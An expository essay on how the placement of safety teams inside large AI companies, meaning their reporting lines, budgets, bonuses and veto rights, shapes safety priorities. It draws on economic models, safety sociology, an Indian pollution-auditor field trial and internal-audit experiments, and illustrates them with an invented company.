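# How the organizational placement of AI teams inside large companies shapes safety priorities

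## What placement means

A team's placement is its position inside a company: whom it reports to, who funds it, what results it must deliver and what it has the power to stop. In 2026, Google decided to move about 90 people who assess the risks of its AI models out of Google DeepMind, which builds the models, and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy, as DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, some staff worried about their independence and access to developers, while Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on safety.

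Banks, car makers and space agencies have moved their risk and safety staff around for decades, and each move raises the question of whether a unit's place in the organization changes the risks that the organization accepts. In AI, the question concerns frontier units, which train a company's most capable general-purpose models, and safety units, whose main task is to find, assess or reduce the risks of what other teams build.

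### The four parts of placement

Placement has four parts, and an organization chart shows only one of them, who reports to whom. An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates how much the parts can conflict. It sells phones, office software and cloud computing, and it also trains large AI models.

| Part of placement | Meaning | Larkfield's safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The chain of managers who set a unit's work, pay and promotions, up to the chief executive or board | The head of safety reports to the chief executive |
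| Budget owner | The manager or body that decides how much money, staff and computing power a unit gets | The cloud division decides how many chips the unit may use |
| Performance metrics | The measured results on which the company judges and pays a unit's people | Bonuses depend on finishing each review within ten working days |
| Decision rights | Formal power to approve, delay or stop something, such as a model release | The unit recommends, and the head of products decides |

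Suppose Larkfield finishes a new model, and the safety unit wants to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The full tests need 1,000 chips for ten days, but the cloud division has promised most of its chips to paying customers and offers 200. If the testers asked for more time, they would miss their target and lose their bonuses, so they run a fifth of the tests and recommend a delay on weak evidence. The head of products releases the model. Nobody has broken a rule, and the head of safety can still appeal to the chief executive, but has little evidence to support an appeal.

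The same unit could instead sit three levels down, inside the frontier unit, with a fixed share of the chips, bonuses for the faults it finds and a written right to hold any release until the chief executive overrules it. It would look weaker on the organization chart, but it would probably find more faults and stop more releases.

Real companies split these powers too. Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

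The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, also separates the parts. Under Commitment 8 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers should have an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. The commitment covers resources separately, including computing power and access to information as well as money and staff. It also lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as one sign of a healthy risk culture. It does not mention whether the monitoring executive can stop a release, so a developer could follow it closely and still have something like Larkfield's arrangement.

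### Two questions about position

The placement of AI teams can mean where the frontier unit sits in the company or where the safety unit sits relative to the frontier unit. People who discuss placement often treat these as one question.

Larkfield's frontier unit could be a research lab that answers to the chief executive, or a department of the division that sells office software. Its placement affects the pressure on the people who build the models, because a department of the software division has customers waiting and launch dates to meet. In either case, the safety unit could be inside the frontier unit, next to it, or in a distant part of the company such as the legal department. The safety unit's placement affects how much its staff learn about a model and whether the model's builders can overrule them.

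A company can move its model-building teams and its responsible-AI teams at the same time, which is one reason the effects of their placement are hard to separate. In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that all the Google Research teams focused on building models would join Google DeepMind. In the same memo, he moved Research's responsible-AI teams there too, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If Google's models had become safer or more dangerous afterwards, an outsider could not have told which move was responsible.

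The distinction also matters when comparing companies. A tech conglomerate has several large businesses, including frontier AI, and can choose where to place the frontier unit. A standalone AI company mainly builds and sells models, so the frontier unit makes up much of the company, but it still has to decide where to put its safety staff. Evidence that standalone companies are more or less careful than conglomerates would not settle whether safety staff belong inside the lab.

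### Solid lines and dotted lines

Large companies combine two ways of grouping people. A business unit is responsible for its own products, costs and revenue, as Larkfield's cloud division is. A functional line is a chain of command for one profession, such as engineering, law or safety, that runs outside the business units.

Many employees therefore have two bosses. On an organization chart, a solid line connects an employee to the manager who directs their daily work, controls most of the money for it and writes their performance review. A dotted line connects the employee to a second manager, who adds guidance and oversight. Managers call this arrangement a matrix. American aerospace companies developed it in the 1950s, and it spread more widely in the 1970s.

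Suppose a Larkfield safety engineer works with the cloud division. If the engineer's solid line runs to the head of cloud, a warning that would delay a cloud launch goes to the person who decides the engineer's pay. If it runs to the head of safety, the engineer can give the warning at less personal risk, but the cloud managers may then stop inviting the engineer to design meetings.

### The three lines model

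Many companies divide risk management according to the three lines model, called the three lines of defense in older texts. The first line is the people who make and sell the products and manage the risks those products create. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk and compliance, who support, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks how well everyone else manages risk.

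The origins of the three lines of defense model are obscure. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) dates the first explicit mentions to 2003 and describes how regulators took the model up after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. It cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of respondents said their organization followed the model. Schuett found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies had adopted it, though all of them seemed to have an internal audit team.

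In an AI company, Schuett's version makes research leads and product managers responsible for the risks of their own models, with the heads of research and technology above them. A chief risk officer leads the specialists who challenge them. Schuett observes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do this work but rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, and advises companies to avoid assigning it to these teams. A safety unit that both designs and tests a model's safeguards is partly checking its own work.

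The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard text of the three lines model, which treats the lines as roles that companies may combine, even in one person. The text considers risk specialists part of management, and "never fully independent" of it whatever their reporting lines, because they support and challenge decisions that belong to management. Banking supervisors use stricter language. The Bank for International Settlements publishes a definition under which risk management and compliance, like internal audit, have "a responsibility independent from management". The two positions are closer in practice, since the IIA also accepts that a chief risk officer may report directly to the board and that the law requires such arrangements at some financial institutions. Still, when an AI company describes its safety unit as independent, the word could mean anything from a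 separate office to a direct reporting line to the board.

The IIA reserves full independence for internal audit and sets conditions beyond the reporting line. The board hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and provides the resources. Auditors have free access to people and data, and they do not audit work they were recently responsible for. The head of audit may still have a second, administrative reporting line to a senior manager.

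Even so, the builders remain responsible. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, concluded from discussions with practitioners that the decision-makers closest to where a risk arises should own it, with expert challenge from the second line. FMSB warns that problems may persist or come back when companies spread responsibility across teams and nobody answers for the whole.

### Closeness and independence

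A safety unit close to the builders hears about a design choice while it is still easy to change, and its staff know the system well enough to ask difficult questions about it. Pichai made this case for the 2024 move. But risk specialists who are too close to profit-seekers can adopt their willingness to take risks, according to one of the criticisms of the three lines model that Schuett collects, mostly from finance.

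Keeping risk specialists at a distance from operating managers protects against that, but the specialists may then see only what the managers choose to show them, and may not realize it. They may also lack the skill to challenge what they do see.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine the same trade-off for auditors. A company's own employees know its systems and can follow a problem over time, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company's technology and may be unable to tell whether a safeguard works in practice or exists only on paper. It also needs access to secrets that a frontier developer may consider too risky to share. Gomez and colleagues prefer a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular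 jobs. They base this on professional standards and practice in other industries, since there are few examples from AI companies to study.

Reviewers who judge a company from too far away can miss serious failures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit bureau that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. The company had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, and someone who read only those documents might have been satisfied, even though staff had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

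The trade-off is less strict than a single scale from near to far would suggest, because placement has several parts that a company can set separately. It can give a distant unit the right to see every test result, and it can protect the pay of safety staff who sit beside the builders. The IIA makes a similar point about auditors, whose independence "does not imply isolation".

A right of access does little for people who do not know what to ask for. The Google staff who objected in 2026 feared that, with less contact with the developers, they might no longer ask the right research questions. Formal independence can also fail. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for such a function but warns that senior management can capture it.

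### Why the evidence is hard to read

In 2022, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the popular three lines model reduces risk. Researchers cannot assign structures to companies at random, and companies apply the model so differently that comparisons between them mean little. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited business units within the same company, and found that managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. This method removes the differences between companies, but companies choose which units to audit, and managers' perceptions may not match the actual risk.

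The deeper problem is selection. Companies choose their own structure, and they often change it after an accident. An invented example shows how much this can mislead. Suppose 100 companies in a hazardous business each have a 20% chance of a serious accident each year, and 100 in a safer business each have a 5% chance. In the first year, 20 of the hazardous companies and 5 of the safer ones have an accident. All 25 then set up independent safety units, which have no effect.

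Accidents at those 25 companies will fall from 25 to about four in the second year because the first year was unusually bad for them, so an analyst who credits the new safety units will be wrong. In the second year, the accident rate will be 17% at companies with a safety unit and 12% at those without one, because the companies that had accidents in the first year tend to be the more hazardous ones. An analyst who compares only these rates will wrongly conclude that the units do harm. Selection can also make safety units look more effective than they are. Cautious executives may both build strong units and launch fewer risky products, in which case the units get credit for the effects of the executives' caution.

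Official inquiries are good at establishing who knew what and who overruled whom, because investigators can read internal messages and question the people involved. But they examine failures far more often than successes. If safety staff reported to production managers in eight of ten companies that had accidents, that figure alone would not show that the structure makes accidents more likely, because it might be just as common in companies without accidents.

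Hindsight adds to the difficulty. A safety unit may send 40 warnings in a year, 39 of which come to nothing. After an accident, investigators find the one that mattered, and ignoring it looks reckless, even though the manager who received all 40 did not know which one it was.

The clearest comparisons come from changes that companies did not choose, such as a law that imposes one structure on every bank on the same date. There have been few such changes in AI so far. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers who sign it may divide responsibilities to suit their existing governance.

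## Why placement could matter, in theory

Clean comparisons between company structures are rare, so it helps to work out beforehand how placement could change a company's risks and what an observer would see if it did. Economists have built simple mathematical models of pay, budgets and approval rights. Sociologists have studied why only some of a company's specialists are listened to.

### Paying for speed

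Most jobs combine several tasks, some of which are easier for an employer to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the example of teachers, whose employers can easily measure pupils' test scores but not their curiosity. An engineer who trains AI models has a similar job if the employer can count the launch dates met but not the accidents prevented.

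In a simple version of their model, an employee spends t₁ hours on safety and t₂ hours on speed. The personal cost of the work, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an hour of safety work is exactly as tiring as an hour of speed work. The employer cannot measure safety, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *a* for each hour of speed. The employee chooses the hours that maximize

a·t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

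Moving an hour from safety to speed adds *a* to the employee's pay without making the work any harder. This is true of every safety hour, so any bonus for speed, however small, leads the employee to spend no time on safety.

Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented company, is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and that the personal cost of working T hours is 2(T − 40)² dollars. On salary alone, the engineer works 40 hours and has no reason to object if a manager asks for 15 of them to go to safety. With a bonus of $20 for each hour spent on speed, the engineer works 45 hours, all on speed. A bonus of only $1 an hour would lengthen the week by 15 minutes, but it would still end the safety work.

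Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure the other task well. Their evidence comes from sales and fast food. For example, managers of company-owned burger restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, but they also had the long-term value of a restaurant to protect.

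The all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption about cost and on the employee not caring about safety for its own sake. An engineer who would give up $5 to spend an hour on safety would ignore the $1 bonus but respond to the $20 one. Some safety work also helps engineers work faster, as when good testing tools catch faults that would have delayed a launch. In such cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general model shows that a bonus for the measured task can increase effort on the unmeasured one.

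Their other remedy is to divide the jobs. One person takes the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak bonuses or none, and another takes the easily measured tasks, with strong bonuses. This supports having a separate safety unit on fixed salaries, but only if safety tasks can be separated from the rest of the work. People who build models decide every day how carefully to filter data or check a training run, and a company cannot hand those decisions to another department. A separate unit also does little good if the company then pays it for speed, as Larkfield does.

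### Who pays for an accident

The budget can distort decisions even when nobody earns a bonus. In the following illustration, with invented figures, a unit decides how much to spend on safety, *s*. An accident would cost the company L, of which the unit bears a share λ. The chance of an accident is p(s) = p₀·exp(−s/k), where p₀ is the chance with no safety spending, and each additional *k* of spending cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. A unit that considers only its own costs minimizes

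s + λLp(s).

It keeps spending until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives

s = k·ln(λLp₀/k) and p(s) = k/(λL).

Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, the chance without safety spending is 10%, and *k* is $20 million.

| Share of the loss that the unit bears | Safety spending | Risk of an accident | Spending plus expected loss, for the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
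| 100% | $78 million | 0.2% | $98 million |
| 10% | $32 million | 2% | $232 million |
| 2% or less | Nothing | 10% | $1 billion |

At a 10% share of the losses, the unit saves $46 million and adds $180 million to the company's expected losses. Managers can do this without being reckless, because their share may be small for ordinary reasons. A scandal may mainly hurt the company's other products, or an accident may happen after the managers have moved to new jobs.

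The risk depends only on the product of λ and L. A conglomerate's AI unit that bears a tenth of a $10 billion loss will accept the same risk as a standalone company that bears all of a $1 billion loss. A conglomerate therefore does not get a more careful AI unit just by having more to lose. Head office would have to charge the unit for the loss or set the safety budget itself. To set the budget well, it would need to know how much risk each dollar removes, and the unit probably knows that better.

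Suppose the accident also did $90 billion of damage to the public that the company never had to pay for. With that damage included, the best level of spending would be about $124 million, and the risk would be 0.02%. A unit that bore the company's entire loss would still accept ten times that risk. Changing a unit's placement can align its incentives with the company's interests, but those may differ from the public's.

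### A second signature

Reviewers can mistakenly reject good projects or accept bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares how these mistakes add up under two arrangements of decision-makers: hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at each level, and polyarchies, in which any one of several decision-makers can approve it alone.

Suppose each reviewer at Larkfield passes 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones.

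| Arrangement | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Either of two reviewers can approve | 99% | 51% |
| Both must approve, and they judge independently | 81% | 9% |
| Both must approve, and the second copies the first half the time | 85.5% | 19.5% |
| Both must approve, and the second always copies the first | 90% | 30% |

A company can end up with the second arrangement unintentionally if a product team can ask another office after one refuses.

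The 9% figure is 30% times 30%, which is correct only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. When both report to the same boss, the second reviewer may know that the boss wants the launch and that a colleague has already agreed to it. If the second reviewer copies the first with probability *c*, the share of dangerous models that get through is 0.09 + 0.21*c*. Copying half the time removes half of the protection that the second reviewer adds. If the second reviewer always copies, the share is 30%, the same as with one reviewer, even though the written procedure still requires two. Separate bosses do not guarantee independence, because both reviewers may rely on the same test report from the developers.

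Adding a reviewer stops more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. If 95 of every 100 models are safe, a single reviewer wrongly holds back 9.5 safe models and releases 1.5 dangerous ones. Two independent reviewers hold back about 18 safe models and release about 0.5 dangerous ones if both must approve a release. The second reviewer is worth adding if releasing a dangerous model does at least eight times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also includes the cost of evaluation, so the best number of reviewers depends on the stakes.

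### Arguing both sides

Larkfield could ask one analyst to look for reasons both to launch a model early and to delay it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why one person may do this badly. In the paper's model, an organization cannot see how hard people search for evidence, so it rewards them according to the decision that follows. If the analyst finds a strong reason for each side, the two cancel out and the launch date stays the same, so the analyst gets the same reward as for finding nothing.

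Suppose each search costs the analyst $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, and Larkfield pays a bonus whenever the evidence changes the date. Searching on one side gives the analyst a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching on both sides raises the chance only to 48%, because the date changes only when exactly one search succeeds. To make the second search worthwhile, Larkfield must offer a bonus of $12,500, so it pays an average of $6,000 for $2,000 worth of effort.

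Two analysts could instead take one side each and earn a bonus when their own side prevails. Each then has a 24% chance of earning it, a bonus of about $4,170 is enough, and Larkfield's average bill falls to $2,000. The advantage of using two analysts grows as searches become more likely to succeed. If each search succeeded half the time, a single analyst would gain nothing from a second search, so no bonus of this kind would motivate one.

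This supports having a safety unit that openly argues for caution while someone else argues for the launch. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends Dewatripont and Tirole's work, concludes that people who already favor one side are cheaper to hire as advocates than impartial people. By that reasoning, a company need not worry that its safety staff are more anxious than everyone else. But advocates have a motive to hide evidence that hurts their case, and the system needs a judge who is not one of them. Larkfield has no such judge, because its head of products both argues for launches and decides on them.

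### Authority without information

The right to decide is of limited use to someone who does not understand the options. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about the options will usually approve a subordinate's proposal, because changing it could make it worse.

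In their model, the boss learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the option the boss prefers. An uninformed boss accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, and if neither knows the facts, nothing goes ahead. The subordinate therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − E)e. For example, if a head of safety has the final say but understands one release in ten, and the developers understand nine in ten, then in practice the head of safety decides 10% of the cases and the developers decide 81%.

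Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift control to subordinates, including an overloaded boss, an urgent decision, and several superiors who share the right to intervene, as in a matrix organization. They observe that directors who get involved only once they receive the annual report usually have to accept it. A safety unit that first sees a model in the week of its launch is in much the same position.

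Subordinates put less effort into finding good options when they expect a well-informed boss to overrule them. When their aims differ sharply from the boss's, they may also share less information with a boss who has formal authority. Giving a safety unit a veto could therefore lead developers to share less with it, which adds to the tension between being close to developers and being independent of them.

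The rubber-stamping result assumes that the subordinate's proposals are, on average, good for the boss. A head of safety who expected an unexamined release to do more harm than good would refuse it. A company can get the same effect by requiring developers to supply certain evidence before releasing a model, so that a lack of information delays the release instead of leading to approval.

### Why specialists go unheard

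People may also ignore advice from specialists who understand the problem. In *The Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982), a report for the US Navy's research office, the sociologist Charles Perrow asks why designers so often ignored human-factors engineers, who try to make machines suit the people who operate them.

Placement could matter partly because operators bear the consequences of a bad design, while the designers may never hear about them. Perrow describes a high-pressure steam system that the Navy designed without human-factors engineers and installed in about 100 ships. The system had 37 serious boiler explosions in five years. An admiral later agreed to recommend human-factors engineers to the designers of the next fleet, a program worth several billion dollars, but the human-factors group could spare only eight people.

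The specialists also lacked the usual sources of influence. They were few, so they had few contacts elsewhere in the organization, and they had no spare money or staff to offer other teams. Managers tended to blame operators for accidents, and they associated the specialists with the operators. Much of the specialists' evidence was qualitative, and the design engineers trusted numbers. At Boeing, a human-factors engineer pointed out that the knobs on a new cockpit radio were too hard to turn. The designers gave way only after the engineer measured the force needed to turn the knobs on three earlier aircraft and formally presented the figures. AI safety staff who worry about a harm that has not happened yet may be at a similar disadvantage against colleagues with sales forecasts.

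Perrow suggests giving human-factors engineers both formal power and everyday contact with designers. Their sign-off would be required, they would sit near the designers, and promising design engineers would spend time working in the human-factors group. Perrow also suggests keeping the specialists in groups of about seven or more instead of scattering them. A senior reporting line would not by itself provide any of this.

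Perrow describes most of the analysis of designers as conjecture and knew of no systematic evidence, or even good case studies, on the point. Outside pressure may also have mattered more than organizational structure in one of the examples, commercial aviation. Human-factors engineers had more influence there, but customers could also choose another aircraft, and a strong pilots' union investigated accidents.

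### Structure, culture and leadership

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes the broader claim that an organization's culture is "determined to a large extent by its organisational structure" (*Organising for Safety*, 2019, first page, quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, 2019). Drawing on cases from oil, mining and the Australian Air Force, Hopkins argues that decentralized companies let profit and production take precedence over safety, and recommends central control of risk.

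The clearest example is a train crash at Glenbrook in New South Wales. *The use and abuse of culture* (Hopkins, 2018) describes how the inquiry partly blamed a culture of punctuality, since the driver had been speeding to make up time. The railway had a large system for producing that culture. Staff sent punctuality figures to top managers twice a day, supervisors interrogated late drivers, and in extreme cases drivers could be fined or suspended.

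The oil company BP tried to change its culture without such an apparatus. A few months before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, it trained staff to notice early signs of danger, and they began to report them. Hopkins found that BP had set aside no resources for dealing with the reports, and that the staff soon became disillusioned.

Hopkins argues for central control because, in Balu's summary of the argument about Texas City, managers with commercial priorities can discount safety information before it reaches the top. If each of four managers in a chain passes on 70% of the serious warnings they receive, only 24% reach the top. The same arithmetic explains why requiring several signatures protects against bad releases. A separate functional line for safety would shorten the route for warnings. Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo propose one for an oil and gas company in *How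 do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, after studying three episodes there that ended badly. They did not compare the company with one organized differently.

Many managers and psychologists would look first to leadership rather than structure. Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist whom Hopkins quotes, argued that leaders create cultures through what they notice, measure and reward. If he is right, staff will soon learn to ignore a good reporting structure under a chief executive who is indifferent to safety, and they may work carefully even in a poor one if the chief executive cares about it.

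Hopkins considers the two views compatible, because leaders who want a certain culture have to build the structure that produces it. But this makes structure depend on leaders. When Safety Solutions, a trade publication, asked what could be done without support at the top, Hopkins replied, "It's hopeless, you won't get anywhere." A strong safety unit may therefore be mostly a sign of good leadership. Perrow defends structure on more practical grounds, arguing that it is easier to change than people's personalities and easier to obtain than a perfect leader.

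The claim that structure creates culture is also partly true by definition. Hopkins defines culture as an organization's collective practices, and describes the monitoring of train drivers both as part of the punctuality culture and as the structure that created it. To test the claim, a researcher would have to record the structure from budgets, reporting lines and written powers, and separately observe how people behave.

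Centralization may make leadership matter more. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) presents a theoretical model in which the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralized. The performance of a central safety function could therefore vary widely from one head to the next.

### What later evidence could show

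Each account leads to a prediction that evidence could contradict.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask model | Safety work that nobody measures shrinks when a company introduces bonuses for speed or sales | Staff keep doing it at the same rate |
| Budget example | Units take more risk when other parts of the company would bear the loss | Units take the same risks after the company charges them for accidents |
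| Two reviewers | A reviewer with a different boss and separate evidence rejects more of what the first reviewer approved | Reviewers disagree equally often whoever their boss is |
| Advocates | Separate units for launch and caution find more evidence than one unit with both tasks | The combined unit finds as much on both sides |
| Real authority | Earlier access to information changes more decisions than a new formal power | A new veto changes decisions although the unit learns nothing more |
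| Perrow | Specialists gain influence with more staff, more resources and numerical evidence | Small, poorly funded teams win as many disputes |
| Hopkins | Behavior changes after a reorganization under the same leaders | Behavior stays the same until the leaders change |
| Leadership | Behavior changes with a new leader under the same structure | Behavior stays the same until the structure changes |

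Some observations would fit more than one explanation. If a safety unit never uses its veto, it may be approving releases it does not understand, or developers may be fixing problems in advance because they know about the veto. Records of the final decisions would look the same in both cases, so a researcher would need earlier drafts, test results and messages to tell them apart.

The accounts also lead to different predictions about a common reorganization, in which a company moves its safety staff from a business unit to head office. Hopkins would expect the company to take fewer risks, because warnings no longer pass through commercial managers. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that the staff may approve more projects without real scrutiny if they lose touch with the developers. Schein would expect the effect to depend on what the chief executive pays attention to.

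## What experiments and company statistics show

Random assignment would solve the selection problem, but real organizations seldom allow it. The best example of random assignment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists and a pollution regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred factories. Other researchers have given professional auditors hypothetical cases to judge, or have rearranged teams of AI agents. The main evidence on reporting lines at real companies is statistical and comes from banks in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

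### Who pays the checker

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm. The firm visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's air and wastewater, and sends its report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the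 prices plants paid, many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements.

The researchers ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed how those plants were audited in four ways. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. Auditors in the more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while those in the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

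The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of boiler particulate readings were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just below the limit.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random auditor, central pay and surprise checks |
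|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the repeat visits | 19% | 14% |
| Average error in auditors' readings, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 standard deviations too low |

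The new arrangement therefore removed about 80% of the false reports. The researchers also measured emissions again about six months after the last audits and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower, on average, at the plants in the new scheme. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

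The emissions estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants had records of violations and other samples from the same sites were also far above average.

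Random assignment rules out the possibility that cleaner plants chose more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully at plants in the new scheme, where the plant was not paying them, and were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal there. The new scheme attracting better audit firms therefore can't fully explain the result.

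The higher fee does not explain the result by itself either. It was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it. On average, an auditor would have made more profit by taking the new fee and continuing to invent the figures.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues expect them to work best together. For example, surprise checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor new clients, and a randomly assigned auditor on a very low fee still could not afford to take the measurements. The timing suggests that accuracy pay mattered. Reported pollution at the plants in the scheme had been falling over the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy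 pay began. But this comparison was not randomized, so something else that changed at the start of the year could explain the jump.

The trial changed two of the four parts of placement, the budget owner and the performance metrics. It also took away the plant's power to choose its auditor. The auditors gained no decision rights, because only the regulator could punish a plant. The regulator did so often. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants at least once. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants cleaned up because they knew an honest report would reach an authority willing to act. If a company copied the payment scheme but its leaders ignored the reports, the reports might become more honest without the products becoming safer.

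Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, and Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of it. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, differences between companies cannot explain the result, but the teams may have differed in skill or information. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

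### Whom the checker reports to

A safety unit's staff are employees, so internal auditors are a closer parallel than the outside auditors in Gujarat. The usual advice is for internal auditors to report to the board's audit committee instead of to management, so that they feel freer to deliver bad news.

Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this on 172 experienced internal auditors and found the opposite. The auditors assessed a company's fraud risk, and the researchers varied both that risk and the reporting line. Auditors rated the risk lower when they reported directly to the audit committee than when they reported to management.

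Norman and colleagues propose fear as the explanation. The auditors perceived more personal threats in taking a high risk rating to the committee than in taking it to management. If a safety engineer at Larkfield tells the head of products about a possible fault, the two of them may fix it quietly. If the engineer tells the board, the head of products has to answer for it in front of the people who can dismiss them both, and the engineer will look foolish if the fault turns out to be minor. A direct line to the board therefore gives the engineer's warnings more force, but a mistaken warning can also do more harm to the engineer.

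Later experiments have had mixed results. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, gave 79 internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a large investment. The auditors recommended the investment more strongly to the committee than to management, which the researchers had not expected. As in the earlier study, the auditors gave the board the more reassuring message.

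By contrast, when the company in the case used internal audit as a training post for future managers, as many companies do, auditors who reported to management rated the investment's risks closer to what management wanted. When it did not, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings. Auditors who hope to move into management have a reason to please managers, so their next job may matter as much as their current reporting line.

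That result has not held up well. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, surveyed internal auditors in the United States and India. The study compared management trainees with career auditors, with each group reporting either to the chief financial officer or to the chair of the audit committee. Trainees and career auditors judged fraud and control risks similarly, and the reporting line did not significantly change how the two groups compared.

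The subject of the bad news may also matter. Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, asked internal auditors how serious various weaknesses were. When management had the main influence over internal audit, the auditors were somewhat less likely to classify a fault in a single process as a serious weakness, which supports the usual advice. But when the audit committee had the main influence, there were signs that they might under-report weaknesses in the committee itself. Under either arrangement, they were more reluctant to call a poor "tone at the top" serious than to call a fault in a single process serious.

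*Effects of Influence of Audit Committee and Senior Managers* (Naghdi, Salmanzadeh Aghdam and colleagues, 2025) repeated the basic design with 123 internal auditors in Iran. They too judged faults in a single process more severely than company-wide weaknesses. Whether management or the audit committee had more influence made no difference to their ratings of company-wide weaknesses. The auditors were a convenience sample, and many Iranian companies created their internal audit units only recently, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Still, two experiments in different countries suggest that auditors are more willing to criticize a procedure than to criticize senior management. Larkfield's safety unit might similarly report a badly designed test readily but hesitate to report that the chief executive's launch schedule left too little time for testing.

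The experimenters set the reporting line, so these results cannot be explained by careful companies choosing a particular structure. But participants have nothing real at stake. Gramling and Schneider note that their participants' answers did not affect their pay or jobs. This is a particular problem for an explanation based on fear, since an auditor may be braver in an experiment than at work, or may exaggerate dangers that seldom arise in practice. Because the results conflict, they give little reason to expect that reporting to the board would by itself make safety staff more candid.

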